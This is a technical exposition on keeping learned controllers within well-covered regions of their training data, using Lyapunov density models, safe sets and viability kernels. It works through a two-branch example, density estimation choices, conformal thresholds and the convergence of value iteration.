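# Keeping an agent within in-distribution states: density-based value functions, safe sets and viability

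## Why checking density at each step does not keep an agent in-distribution

A learned controller chooses actions for a real or simulated machine using a function fitted to recorded data. Engineers use such controllers for legged robots, exoskeletons and other systems whose equations are unknown or too complicated to write down. The fitted function is dependable on inputs that resemble the recordings but can be badly wrong elsewhere, so researchers in control theory and machine learning have looked for ways to keep an agent, for as long as it runs, in situations that its training data covers well. Checking before each step whether that step looks familiar does not achieve this, even when the check is perfect.

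At each time step, the agent is in a state s, a list of numbers describing its situation (for a robot, the angles and velocities of its joints). It takes an action a, and the dynamics f, the rule that determines the next state, give s' = f(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent receives a reward at each step, and its task is to maximize the total. The training data consists of recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action and the next state.

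The training distribution P(s, a) measures how heavily the recordings cover state s together with action a. Its value is the density of that pair. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, fix a threshold c > 0 and define the in-distribution set

D_c = {(s, a) : P(s, a) ≥ c}.

Every pair outside this set is out-of-distribution (OOD). The set contains state-action pairs, so even a state that appears thousands of times in the data forms an OOD pair with an action that was never tried there. Kang and colleagues concede that predictions can be inaccurate even for pairs inside D_c, but they use the condition because it is simple and has long been used in earlier work. Estimating P from samples and choosing c are separate problems, but per-step checking fails even when the agent knows P exactly.

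### How planning seeks out a model's errors

Many learned controllers plan using a model fitted to the recorded transitions. They use the model to predict where candidate sequences of actions would lead, and search for the sequence with the best predicted outcome. The number of steps in the sequence is the planning horizon, H. In model-predictive control (MPC), the agent executes only the first action of the best sequence found, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

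A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates keeps some that are good and some that score well only because the model errs in their favour. This problem, called model exploitation, does not arise in plain prediction. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured it on world models, which are networks that predict the future in a compressed description of camera images. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats the cycle 30 times. On a task called Wall, where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, they executed the current plan after every cycle. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 cycles and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan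 had solved.

The effect varies widely across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems in this way, and six lost at most 8%. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, had found the cross-entropy method nearly immune. On a maze task, its predicted and simulated outcomes stayed close, but they moved further and further apart with a planner that follows the model's gradients. Tian and colleagues also recorded no losses on the same maze with the same family of world model, so the immunity seems to depend as much on the task as on the planner. Some of the losses on Wall also arise because position labels in the released training data disagree with the images. A planner can exploit errors inside the region the data covers as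 well as outside it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the general point that minimising the predicted distance to a goal does nothing to keep the actions or the predicted states within the data, though not every optimised plan leaves it.

A simple per-step remedy is to clip every action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, clipping reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Tian and colleagues measured how far each plan's predicted end state lay from the nearest training example, but this distance separated failing plans from working ones only about as well as chance. The search had already selected plans whose predicted end states looked successful, and successful end states resemble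 the training data.

### How a controller changes the states it meets

A controller that does no search can also drift away from its training data. Ordinary statistical learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. A controller breaks this assumption because each action affects the next input.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on the states it reaches itself. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if the policy stays on the expert's states, but may be as high as 10 on the states it reaches itself. The number can grow this much because a wrong action puts the policy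 in a state the expert never demonstrated, where another mistake is more likely. The paper proposes asking the expert for the right action in the states the learner actually visits and retraining on the enlarged dataset, which works only if the expert is still available.

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as joint torques are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes an execution error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and plain imitation does well if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations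 spread widely enough.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) demonstrates the drift in a small simulation of a control loop. Lippi trained a network on 150 samples from a simulated exoskeleton joint making small movements, froze it, and added its output to that of a conventional controller. The joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs. Deployment alone would have made fewer runs diverge, because Lippi also demanded larger movements than the recordings contained, and these involved a stiffness that the training data hardly showed.

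In these examples, the dynamics stay fixed while the visited inputs change. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes this as covariate shift, in which the errors to expect in any given state stay the same but the controller reaches different states. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) treats the case where other agents change their behaviour in response to a new controller, so old recordings no longer show how they will act. A density threshold computed from old recordings can address covariate shift if f has not changed, but it offers no protection against such a change in other agents' behaviour.

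Staying close to the behaviour that produced the data would limit the shift. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning policies from fixed recordings, notes that this behaviour, and any policy near it, may be much worse than the best policy one could learn from the same data. Confining the agent to D_c is less restrictive, because the agent may combine recorded steps in ways that nobody recorded, as long as the data covers each step well.

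### Why the check has to look ahead

Suppose the controller may take any action with P(s, a) ≥ c. This rule is greedy because it checks only the current state-action pair, not what comes after it. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) illustrates the weakness with a drone flying towards a tree. A rule against colliding in the next time step lets the drone fly straight on until it is too close to turn. Kang calls such a position irrecoverable because, although it is safe in itself, every continuation from it ends in a crash. Similarly, a state can lie in a dense region of the data even though every continuation from it leads to a sparse region.

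The agent needs a set in which it can remain. A set of states is control-invariant if, from each state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the agent inside forever, even if other actions may lead out. Similarly, a set of state-action pairs is control-invariant if, after any pair in the set, the next state has at least one action that forms another pair in the set. D_c generally does not meet this condition, because P measures only how often pairs occur, not where they lead.

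Control theorists find control-invariant sets with the help of Lyapunov functions, which work like a measure of energy. A control Lyapunov function W assigns every state a non-negative number that is zero only at a chosen resting point, and in every state it must satisfy the condition

W(f(s, a)) ≤ W(s) for at least one action a.

A marble released in a bowl never rises above its starting height. Similarly, an agent that starts in a state with W(s) ≤ k can choose an action at every step that does not raise W. The set of all states with W(s) ≤ k is therefore control-invariant for any k. The Lyapunov density model applies this idea to a data distribution instead of a resting point.

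### The two-branch example

Applying the density check to every step of a plan, instead of only the next one, does not remove the need for such a function. Kang and colleagues show this with a small problem on the integer line, where the planner has the exact dynamics and densities, so there is no model error. States and actions are integers, the next state is s + a, and the agent starts at 0. The reward equals the action, so moving right earns a positive reward and moving left earns a negative one.

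For a planning horizon of H = 3, the data might come from a game in which a player starts at 0, takes four actions and stops. In half of the games, the player walks left to −3 and stands still for the fourth action. In the other half, the player walks right to 3 and then moves 0 to 99 places further right at random, with all K = 100 moves equally likely. Each game contributes four state-action pairs, and the densities are as follows.

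| Part of the line | Pairs (state, action) | Density of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Left branch | (0, −1), (−1, −1), (−2, −1) | 1/8 |
| Left end | (−3, 0) | 1/8 |
| Right branch | (0, +1), (1, +1), (2, +1) | 1/8 |
| Right end | (3, 0), (3, 1), …, (3, 99) | 1/800 |
| Everywhere else | all other pairs | 0 |

Suppose an MPC planner requires a density of at least 1/8 at each of its three steps. Only two plans from state 0 meet this requirement. Three steps left gives a total reward of −3 and three steps right gives 3, so the planner chooses right. The constraint covers the state-action pairs at states 0, 1 and 2, but the plan ends on arrival at state 3, so the constraint does not cover any action the agent could take there.

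The agent moves to 1 and plans again. A three-step plan now has to include a pair at 3, where no density exceeds 1/800, so no plan meets the threshold. The planner has detected the problem one step too late. The action −1 would take the agent back to 0, but no player ever moved left from 1, so that pair has density zero. The only well-covered action at 1 leads to 2, the only one at 2 leads to 3, and at 3 even the highest-density action has a hundredth of the required density. The drone hits the tree because of its momentum, whereas this agent is stuck only because of missing data.

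An agent that goes left escapes all this. It takes −1 until it reaches −3 and then stands still, at density 1/8 on every step for all time. (The paper's appendix prints the condition for taking −1 as s < H, which would march the agent past −3 and off the data; the construction needs s > −H.)

Changing the threshold c does not fix the three-step planner. Any c above 1/8 forbids every action at the start. If c is above 1/800 and at most 1/8, the agent still goes right. If c is 1/800 or less, the sparse end passes the density check.

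A longer horizon helps with this data set. A four-step plan to the right must include a pair at 3, so it fails the check at the start and the planner goes left. But if both branches are one step longer, with density 1/10 on each pair along them, the four-step planner goes right. A planner with any finite horizon H fails on a data set with two branches of length H and density 1/(2(H + 1)) on each pair along them, and a larger K makes the density at the right end arbitrarily small. Kang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the density that such a planner can maintain when its model is imperfect, but the bound holds only up to step H.

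Engineers also cannot lengthen the horizon at will, because longer plans take more computation and accumulate more errors from the learned model. Kang and colleagues say typical horizons in model-based reinforcement learning are as short as 10 or 20 steps, about 150 times shorter than the full task.

The example shows that such traps can exist, but not how common they are. It needs a reward that points towards the sparse end and recordings that run one way. If players had also moved left from 1 and 2 often enough, the agent could have turned round. But one-way recordings are not unusual, since demonstrations by an expert who always heads for the goal tend to run one way.

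At c = 1/8, the set D_c contains seven pairs. The agent can keep the density at or above c forever from the four pairs on the left, but not from the three on the right. The two actions available at the start, (0, −1) and (0, +1), have the same density, so checking P at that state cannot distinguish them. They differ in whether the agent can keep the density at or above c forever after taking them, which depends on both P and f.

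## Choosing the density estimate and the threshold

The two-branch example assumed exact densities. The designer of a real controller has only recorded data, so they have to decide which density to estimate, how to estimate it, and how low it may fall before a pair counts as OOD. A function that looks ahead cannot correct a bad choice, because it takes the density and the threshold as given.

### States, actions or pairs

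The density of a pair is a product,

P(s, a) = P(s) · P(a | s),

where P(s) measures how often the recorded agent was in state s, and P(a | s) how often it took action a once it was there. A designer could put a threshold on any of the three. In the two-branch example they give different verdicts:

| Pair | P(s) | P(a \| s) | P(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| (−3, 0) | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
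| (3, 0) | 1/8 | 1/100 | 1/800 |
| (1, −1) | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

A check on P(s) does not flag state 3, because the players reached it as often as −3, even though they spread out over 100 different actions from there. The check also allows the step left from state 1, though no player ever took it.

P(a | s) detects both problems but does not account for how rare the state is. If one player in a million had strayed to state −10 and stood still, standing still would have a conditional density of 1 there. At a state nobody visited, P(a | s) is undefined, but a neural network fitted to it will still return a number.

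The pair density avoids these mistakes, but it is low where data is spread over many actions as well as where data is scarce. A model trained on 100 neighbouring actions at state 3 may well predict all of them accurately, yet each of those state-action pairs has only a hundredth of the density of standing still at state −3.

All three appear in practice. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a density over states and applies it only to the last state of each plan. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a density over actions given the state. Its algorithm lowers the estimated value of poorly covered actions during training, when every state it uses comes from the recordings, so the rarity of states matters less than it would at run time.

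Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compared two of the options on a simulated car that had to avoid a region missing from its training data. They fitted one density to the compressed state and another to the state and action together, then computed a look-ahead safety function from each. The function correctly classified 56% of the unsafe states when computed from the state-only density and 87% when computed from the state-action density. Both versions correctly classified at least 98% of the safe states. The state-only density does badly because a learned model, given an unfamiliar transition, often predicts a next state that looks familiar.

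### How the estimators work

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, the kernel K, on every recorded point and averages the bumps. For N points x₁, …, x_N in d dimensions and a bump width h, the estimate is

p(x) = (1 / (N hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

Increasing h fills the holes between neighbouring recordings, but too large an h also fills regions that hold no data. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a flat bump and accept any density above zero, so a state passes their check when it lies within a tuned distance of some state from an earlier successful run.

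The method works less well as d grows. A cube that spans a tenth of the range on every axis fills 1% of a two-dimensional space but only 10⁻¹⁵ of a fifteen-dimensional one. The simulated hopping robot in Kang and colleagues' experiments has 12 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions, or fifteen in total. If their 8.5 million recorded transitions filled that space evenly, such a cube would contain about 10⁻⁸ points on average. Real recordings are less sparse than this because they cluster around the motions a robot actually makes. Thananjeyan and colleagues judged the method reasonable for their tasks, which all had fewer than 17 state dimensions, and left larger problems to other estimators.

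A normalizing flow learns an invertible function g that turns the data distribution into a standard normal distribution. With z = g(x), the change-of-variables formula gives the density:

log p(x) = log N(z; 0, I) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The first term is the log density of the normal distribution at z. The second corrects for how much g stretches the space around x. For example, if g(x) = 2x in one dimension, the density at x = 0 is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, since g spreads the data over twice the length. Training adjusts g to maximize the average log p(x) over the recordings.

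Computing the determinant of g's matrix of derivatives is slow for a general network, so designers build g from layers whose derivative matrices are triangular. Each layer's determinant is then the product of its diagonal entries. Kang and colleagues stacked two to four such layers. A continuous flow instead moves each point along a learned velocity field and adds up how much the field expands or contracts along the path.

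Chae and colleagues tested a continuous flow on points from four separate clusters in the plane. A single Gaussian put its peak in the empty space between the clusters. A diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise in steps, produced good samples, but it offers only a lower bound on density, and this bound barely separated the clusters. The flow sampled well and estimated density well. Two dimensions is an easy case, though, and even there the flow always leaves some density in the gaps, because a smooth invertible function cannot split one connected cloud into four pieces. A planner that searches for high reward under a density constraint may find these regions, just as it finds errors in a dynamics model.

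In two of their three tasks, Kang and colleagues replaced the flow's output with a very low density at recorded points where an episode ended early, for instance because the hopper fell. Their results on those tasks therefore reflect some knowledge of failure as well as the density of the data.

Energy-based models do not require an invertible network. The network assigns each point an energy U(x), and the density is exp(−U(x)) / Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−U) over the whole space. Z is usually intractable, but ranking points does not require it. Since −log p(x) = U(x) + log Z, the unknown term shifts every score and any percentile threshold by the same amount. For a model of P(a | s), however, energies cannot be compared across states this way, because Z differs from state to state. Training lowers the energy at recorded points and raises it at points generated by the model. If the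 sampling procedure never reaches some region, training does not raise the energy there, and unfamiliar points in that region can receive low energy.

Disagreement within an ensemble of models is a more direct sign of unreliable predictions than low density. Engineers train several dynamics models on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, and compare their predictions for a given state-action pair. The models agree where data is plentiful and can differ where it is sparse. Kang and colleagues used the variance of five models' predictions as a baseline. Seo and colleagues had each model predict a mean and a spread, then subtracted the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their mixture. The result is zero when all models predict the same distribution, however wide, so randomness in the system does not count as unfamiliarity.

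On the car task, this score gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for plain variance and 0.92 for the pair density. These differences are too small to be a strong reason for choosing one estimator over another. The difference was clearer with a robot arm and camera images, where the compressed state is much larger. There, 72% of runs succeeded safely with disagreement and 66% with density.

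Density and disagreement measure different things. In the two-branch example, the next state is s + a, and an ensemble of linear models fitted to those games would agree about every state-action pair, including the ones nobody tried. Their predictions would all be correct, but a density check would still forbid the untried moves. However, models with the same architecture can also extrapolate wrongly in the same way, so disagreement can be low even when the predictions are wrong.

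### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a robot's recorded positions are spread evenly over 2 metres of track. Their density is 0.5 per metre, or 0.005 per centimetre, so a threshold of c = 0.1 accepts all of them in metres and rejects all of them in centimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres divides the density by 100 for each coordinate that is a length, which adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to E each time. The shift is the same at every point, so it doesn't change the ranking, and a percentile threshold selects the same points in either unit.

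A nonlinear change of variable can alter the ranking itself. Let d be a robot's distance from a wall, with a density of 0.3 per metre from 0 to 2 metres and 0.1 per metre from 2 to 6 metres. The point at 1 metre is three times as dense as the point at 4 metres. Now let the engineer record y = ln d instead. The density of y is

p_Y(y) = p_D(d) · |dd/dy| = d · p_D(d),

which is 0.3 at 1 metre and 0.4 at 4 metres. Neither the robot nor the data has changed, but the 4-metre point is now the denser one. A threshold of 0.2 on the density of d accepts only the nearer of the two points, while a threshold of 0.35 on the density of ln d accepts only the farther one.

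In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh build on this fact to argue that even an exact density is not enough to determine which points are anomalous, in low or high dimensions, and that a detector needs explicit prior knowledge. For a controller, the choice of coordinates supplies part of that knowledge. Ideally, a step of a given size should change the dynamics by a similar amount anywhere in the space, but raw joint angles and velocities may not have this property.

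Another option is to use the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is a second density in the same coordinates. The stretching factor cancels, so the ratio depends on the choice of q but not on the coordinates. The two-branch example avoids the problem because it assigns probabilities to discrete pairs, and these probabilities have no units.

### Foreign inputs that score as likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained flows and two other kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The same reversal occurred with several other pairs of image collections. Kim and Yoon (2026) report in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that a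 flow trained on CIFAR-10 ranks a random CIFAR-10 image above a random SVHN image less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the explanation would hold even if the density estimate were perfect. A model that exactly matches a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions assigns the highest density to the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 10 units away from it, because 100 small deviations add up. Foreign points from a much narrower normal distribution, with standard deviation 0.1, lie close to the origin, so their log density is on average 49.5 higher than that of the familiar samples. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) calls this the problem of typicality.

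Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022) derived a general version, which Kim and Yoon take as their starting point. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the foreign one and P_θ the model. The average log density of familiar inputs minus that of foreign inputs equals

KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how badly the model describes samples from a distribution. When the foreign inputs are much less varied than the familiar ones, the entropy terms can outweigh the KL terms. In the example with 100 dimensions, the sum is 180.8 − 0 − 230.3 = −49.5.

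Researchers have proposed many remedies since 2018. Some divide the likelihood by that of a background model, or correct it for the image's complexity, estimated from its compressed file size. Typicality tests reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. None has fully resolved the paradox. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is still motivated by it and criticizes earlier remedies for relying on one or a few summary numbers. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the paradox in a continuous flow for speech. They detected mispronounced sounds better with measurements of the flow's velocity field than with likelihood.

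Kim and Yoon restore the expected ranking by adding noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that differ from a stored set of familiar ones. The method worked on all ten pairs of collections they tried. It worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. The ranking therefore seems to come mostly from the comparison with stored images, which uses a separately trained network, and the flow's density seems to add little information about what the images contain.

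Most of this evidence comes from images and sound. Kang and colleagues fitted their flows to 3 to 15 physical quantities, which have no background texture to dominate the likelihood. Their constraint also improved control, which suggests the densities were not badly wrong everywhere. But density depends on the choice of coordinates even in low dimensions, and a density model that works on a robot's joint angles may fail on its camera images.

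### Percentiles of the training data

A simple way to set c is to compute the estimated density of every training pair and take a chosen percentile of those values. Kang and colleagues report their thresholds as percentiles so that constraint functions with different units can be compared. They use the percentile to balance protection from model errors against freedom to perform the task.

A small change in percentile can change which states the threshold accepts. In the two-branch example, the sparse right end holds one eighth of the data. An engineer who didn't know this might set the threshold at either the 10th or the 15th percentile of the densities. The 10th percentile is 1/800, which accepts the right end, while the 15th is 1/8, which rejects it.

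Chae and colleagues try two rules for setting the threshold ε on their conditional density P(a | s). The first uses the lowest density of any recorded action, so a single unusual action can determine the threshold for the whole dataset. They recommend it when the data covers many states with little variety in the actions. The second recomputes the threshold from each training batch, and suits data with few states and many different actions. To allow for errors in the flow, they replace the sharp cutoff with a penalty weight max(0, 1 − P(a | s)/ε), so an action at half the threshold density receives half the full penalty.

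Setting the threshold at a percentile of the training densities fixes the share of training pairs that the check rejects. The check may reject a larger share of new pairs from the same source, because a flexible density model tends to assign higher densities to its own training points than to new ones. Computing the percentile on held-out data removes this bias.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from N pairs that played no part in fitting the density. The engineer chooses a tolerated error rate α, computes the score E for each held-out pair, and takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where

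k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new pair from the same source then scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

For example, suppose nine held-out pairs have scores 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.6, and α = 0.2. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 3.8. The corresponding density threshold is c = e^(−3.8) ≈ 0.022. If a tenth pair comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. In eight of those places it is at most 3.8, so the check accepts the pair with probability 80%. For α = 0.05, the guarantee requires at least 19 held-out pairs. With only nine, k would be 10, which exceeds the number of scores, so no finite threshold gives the guarantee.

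The argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution, even if the density model is poor. It requires the ten scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The 80% is an average over possible held-out sets. The threshold's true acceptance rate has a standard deviation across these sets of about 12 percentage points with nine pairs and about 1.3 with 999.

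Consecutive steps of one recording are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the ones before it. Seo and colleagues therefore treat whole trajectories as the units, with disagreement as the score. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level of disagreement that only a small share of its steps exceed, and they apply the conformal rule to these levels. With 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps, N is 100 rather than 100,000. If the tolerated share of steps is 5% and α is 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest level, and a new trajectory keeps at least 95% of its steps within the threshold with probability at least 90%. For an agent that must never leave D_c, the tolerated share can be set to zero. Each trajectory's score is then its maximum disagreement, which makes the guarantee stricter but the threshold looser. Both versions require the new trajectory to come from the same distribution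 as the old ones, and a new controller may break this condition.

The guarantee limits how often the check rejects familiar behaviour, but not how often it accepts foreign behaviour, because the held-out set contains only familiar behaviour. The share of rejected transitions that are actually OOD also depends on how common OOD transitions are. If 990 of 1,000 transitions are familiar and the check rejects 5% of those, it raises about 50 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. The rarity of scores above the threshold in familiar data is therefore not enough to support Seo and colleagues' conclusion that transitions with such scores can reliably count as OOD.

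A conformal threshold can still work well in practice. In the car experiment, Seo and colleagues' calibrated threshold produced a safety function that correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share for safe states to 85%.

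## The value function whose level sets stay in dense regions

After choosing a density and a threshold, a designer still has to find the state-action pairs from which an agent can keep passing the density check. Kang and colleagues start from E = −log P, which is low where data is plentiful. They replace it with a function that is never smaller than E and that the agent can always keep from rising by choosing a suitable next action.

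### The two conditions

A Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a function G(s, a) that meets two conditions at every pair (s, a) with next state s':

- the density condition: G(s, a) ≥ E(s, a);
- the continuation condition: G(s', a') ≤ G(s, a) for at least one action a'.

The definition also requires G to be continuous, although the main theorem does not depend on this. Where P is zero, E is infinite and so is G.

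For a threshold c, the certified set contains all pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −log c. It is a sublevel set of G, meaning the set of points where G is at or below a given value. The theorem states that this set is control-invariant and lies inside D_c. The proof is short:

1. Take any pair (s₀, a₀) in the certified set, so that G(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c.
2. By the continuation condition, the next state s₁ has an action a₁ with G(s₁, a₁) ≤ G(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c. The pair (s₁, a₁) is therefore in the certified set too.
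3. The same reasoning applied to (s₁, a₁) gives an action a₂, then a₃, and so on without end. The agent can stay in the set forever.
4. By the density condition, E ≤ G ≤ −log c at every pair along the way. Since E = −log P, the density is at least c at every step.

The proof holds for any value of c, so one function G provides a certified set for every threshold. The designer can compute G once and choose c afterwards.

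The theorem guarantees only that the agent can stay in dense data. To do so, the agent must pick an action with G(s, a) ≤ −log c at each step, and the theorem ensures that one exists. This is again a greedy check on the current state-action pair, but now it is enough to keep the agent in dense data. Kang points out that the designer does the computationally intensive work of looking ahead once, before the agent runs, instead of at every step.

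### The largest certified sets

Many functions meet the two conditions. If G is an LDM, so is G + 1, but its certified set at threshold c is the same as G's at the stricter threshold of about 2.7c. A function that is infinite everywhere also meets both conditions, but its certified set is empty.

Kang and colleagues therefore look for the maximal LDM, which has the largest certified set at every threshold. They give it in closed form:

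G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t, a_t).

Each possible sequence of later actions has a largest E that the agent meets, including at the current pair (s, a). G(s, a) is the smallest of these maxima over all sequences. Equivalently, e^(−G(s, a)) is the highest density that the agent can stay at or above for all time after taking action a in state s.

The maximal LDM restricts a controller least because its certified set contains every control-invariant subset of D_c. From any pair in such a subset, the agent can continue in a way that keeps E from ever exceeding −log c. The lowest maximum of E achievable from that pair is therefore at most −log c, so the pair is in the certified set. From any pair outside the certified set, the density will eventually fall below c whatever the agent does next, so any other rule with the same guarantee must also forbid that pair. Control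 theorists call the corresponding set of states a viability kernel.

### Looking one step further with each backup

Nobody can try out infinitely many infinite action sequences, but the formula has a recursive structure. The term E(s₀, a₀) does not depend on any later action, so the minimum applies only to the remaining terms:

G(s₀, a₀) = max{ E(s₀, a₀), min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 1 of E(s_t, a_t) }.

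The inner expression is the original problem started one step later, with a free choice of a₁. It equals the smallest value of G available at the next state, which gives

G(s, a) = max{ E(s, a), min over a' of G(s', a') }.

The Bellman equation of reinforcement learning has the same form, except that it adds the reward of the current step to the best value at the next state. With a maximum in place of the sum, a long run of dense steps cannot compensate for one sparse step. (Kang and colleagues also multiply the next value by a discount factor, which matters when G has to be learned from data.)

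Value iteration applies this equation repeatedly. It starts with G₀ = E, computes the right-hand side at every state-action pair to get G₁, then uses G₁ to get G₂, and so on. One pass over all pairs is called a sweep, and the update at a single pair is called a backup. After k sweeps, G_k(s, a) is the smallest worst value of E over the current step and the next k steps.

A backup raises a value when even the best state-action pair at the next state has a worse value, because the agent cannot hold its current density level. Otherwise, the backup leaves the value unchanged. Kang describes this as raising the values of irrecoverable states until they are recoverable with respect to their new values.

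Sweeps take much less computation than enumerating plans. With 100 possible actions, there are 10²⁰ ten-step plans, whereas ten sweeps visit each pair ten times and compare 100 values at each visit.

The starting function matters because the equation has other solutions. In the two-branch example, the pair (−3, 0) leads back to state −3. If its initial value were 10, the backup would return max{2.08, 10} = 10 in every sweep. The resulting function would still be an LDM, but an unnecessarily strict one. The maximal LDM is the smallest solution, and iteration from E approaches it from below. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) describes the same situation for summed costs, where the optimal cost is the smallest solution of Bellman's equation and value iteration that starts at a larger solution stays there.

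### The sweeps on the two-branch example

In the example with H = 3 and K = 100, E is log 8 ≈ 2.08 along both branches and at the left end, and log 800 ≈ 6.68 at the right end. All other pairs have infinite E. The sweeps give these values:

| Pair | E | After 1 sweep | After 2 sweeps | After 3 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), (−1, −1), (−2, −1), (−3, 0) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| (0, +1) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.68 |
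| (1, +1) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| (2, +1) | 2.08 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| (3, 0) | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| (3, 1), …, (3, 99) | 6.68 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

In the first sweep, the backup at (2, +1) takes the larger of its own value, 2.08, and the best value at state 3, 6.68. The high value then moves back one step per sweep until it reaches the start. No value rises on the left branch, because state −3 has an action that leads back to −3 at the same density. A fourth sweep changes no values.

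After three sweeps, G is 6.68 for going right from the start and 2.08 for going left. At c = 1/8 the limit on G is 2.08, so the certified set consists of the four pairs on the left. A planner that requires G ≤ 2.08 goes left even if it plans only one step ahead. With branches of length H, the high value takes H sweeps to reach the start, but those sweeps happen before the agent moves and do not lengthen its plans.

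The LDM also excludes pairs when the threshold is low. At c = 1/800, D_c contains all 107 pairs that occur in the games, but the certified set contains only eight of them: the four on the left, the three on the right branch, and (3, 0). An agent that accepts this density may go right, but it has to stand still once it reaches 3. The other 99 pairs lead to places where the players always stopped, so the data contains no action to take there.

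### When the sweeps reach the right answer

The values G_k never fall from one sweep to the next, since an extra step can't lower the worst E. They also never exceed the maximal LDM, G, which covers all future steps, not only the next k. The values therefore converge to a limit of at most G at every pair where G is finite. In the proof in their paper's appendix, Kang and colleagues then say that this limit is G by definition, which doesn't follow.

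The limit describes what the agent can do over any finite number of steps, and the plan may differ for each number of steps. G requires a single plan that works for all steps. For example, suppose an agent picks up a pencil and releases it on its tip at a tilt the agent chooses. The tilt then doubles at every step until the pencil lies flat. The data covers only the pick-up and tilts strictly between 0 and 1 degree. Let E be 1 at covered pairs and 9 elsewhere.

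To stay in the data for k steps after the release, the agent can start with a tilt of 1/2^(k+1) degrees, which grows to only half a degree after k doublings. This works for every k, so the value of picking up the pencil remains 1 after any number of sweeps of value iteration. But every positive tilt eventually passes 1 degree, and a release at exactly 0 is itself outside the data, so the true value is 9.

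Control theorists have known about this problem since at least Bertsekas's 1972 paper *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, which studied when a controller can keep a system inside a given region forever. The paper constructs a system on a line in which no starting state allows this, although from some states the controller can keep the system inside for any number of steps fixed in advance. Summed costs can cause a similar failure. In an example from Bertsekas's 2015 paper, an agent at position x ≥ 0 either stops at a cost of 1 or moves right by any positive amount at a cost of x. From position 0, it can postpone stopping for any fixed number of steps at almost no cost by taking tiny steps. Value iteration therefore estimates the cost from position 0 as zero at every iteration, while the true cost is 1.

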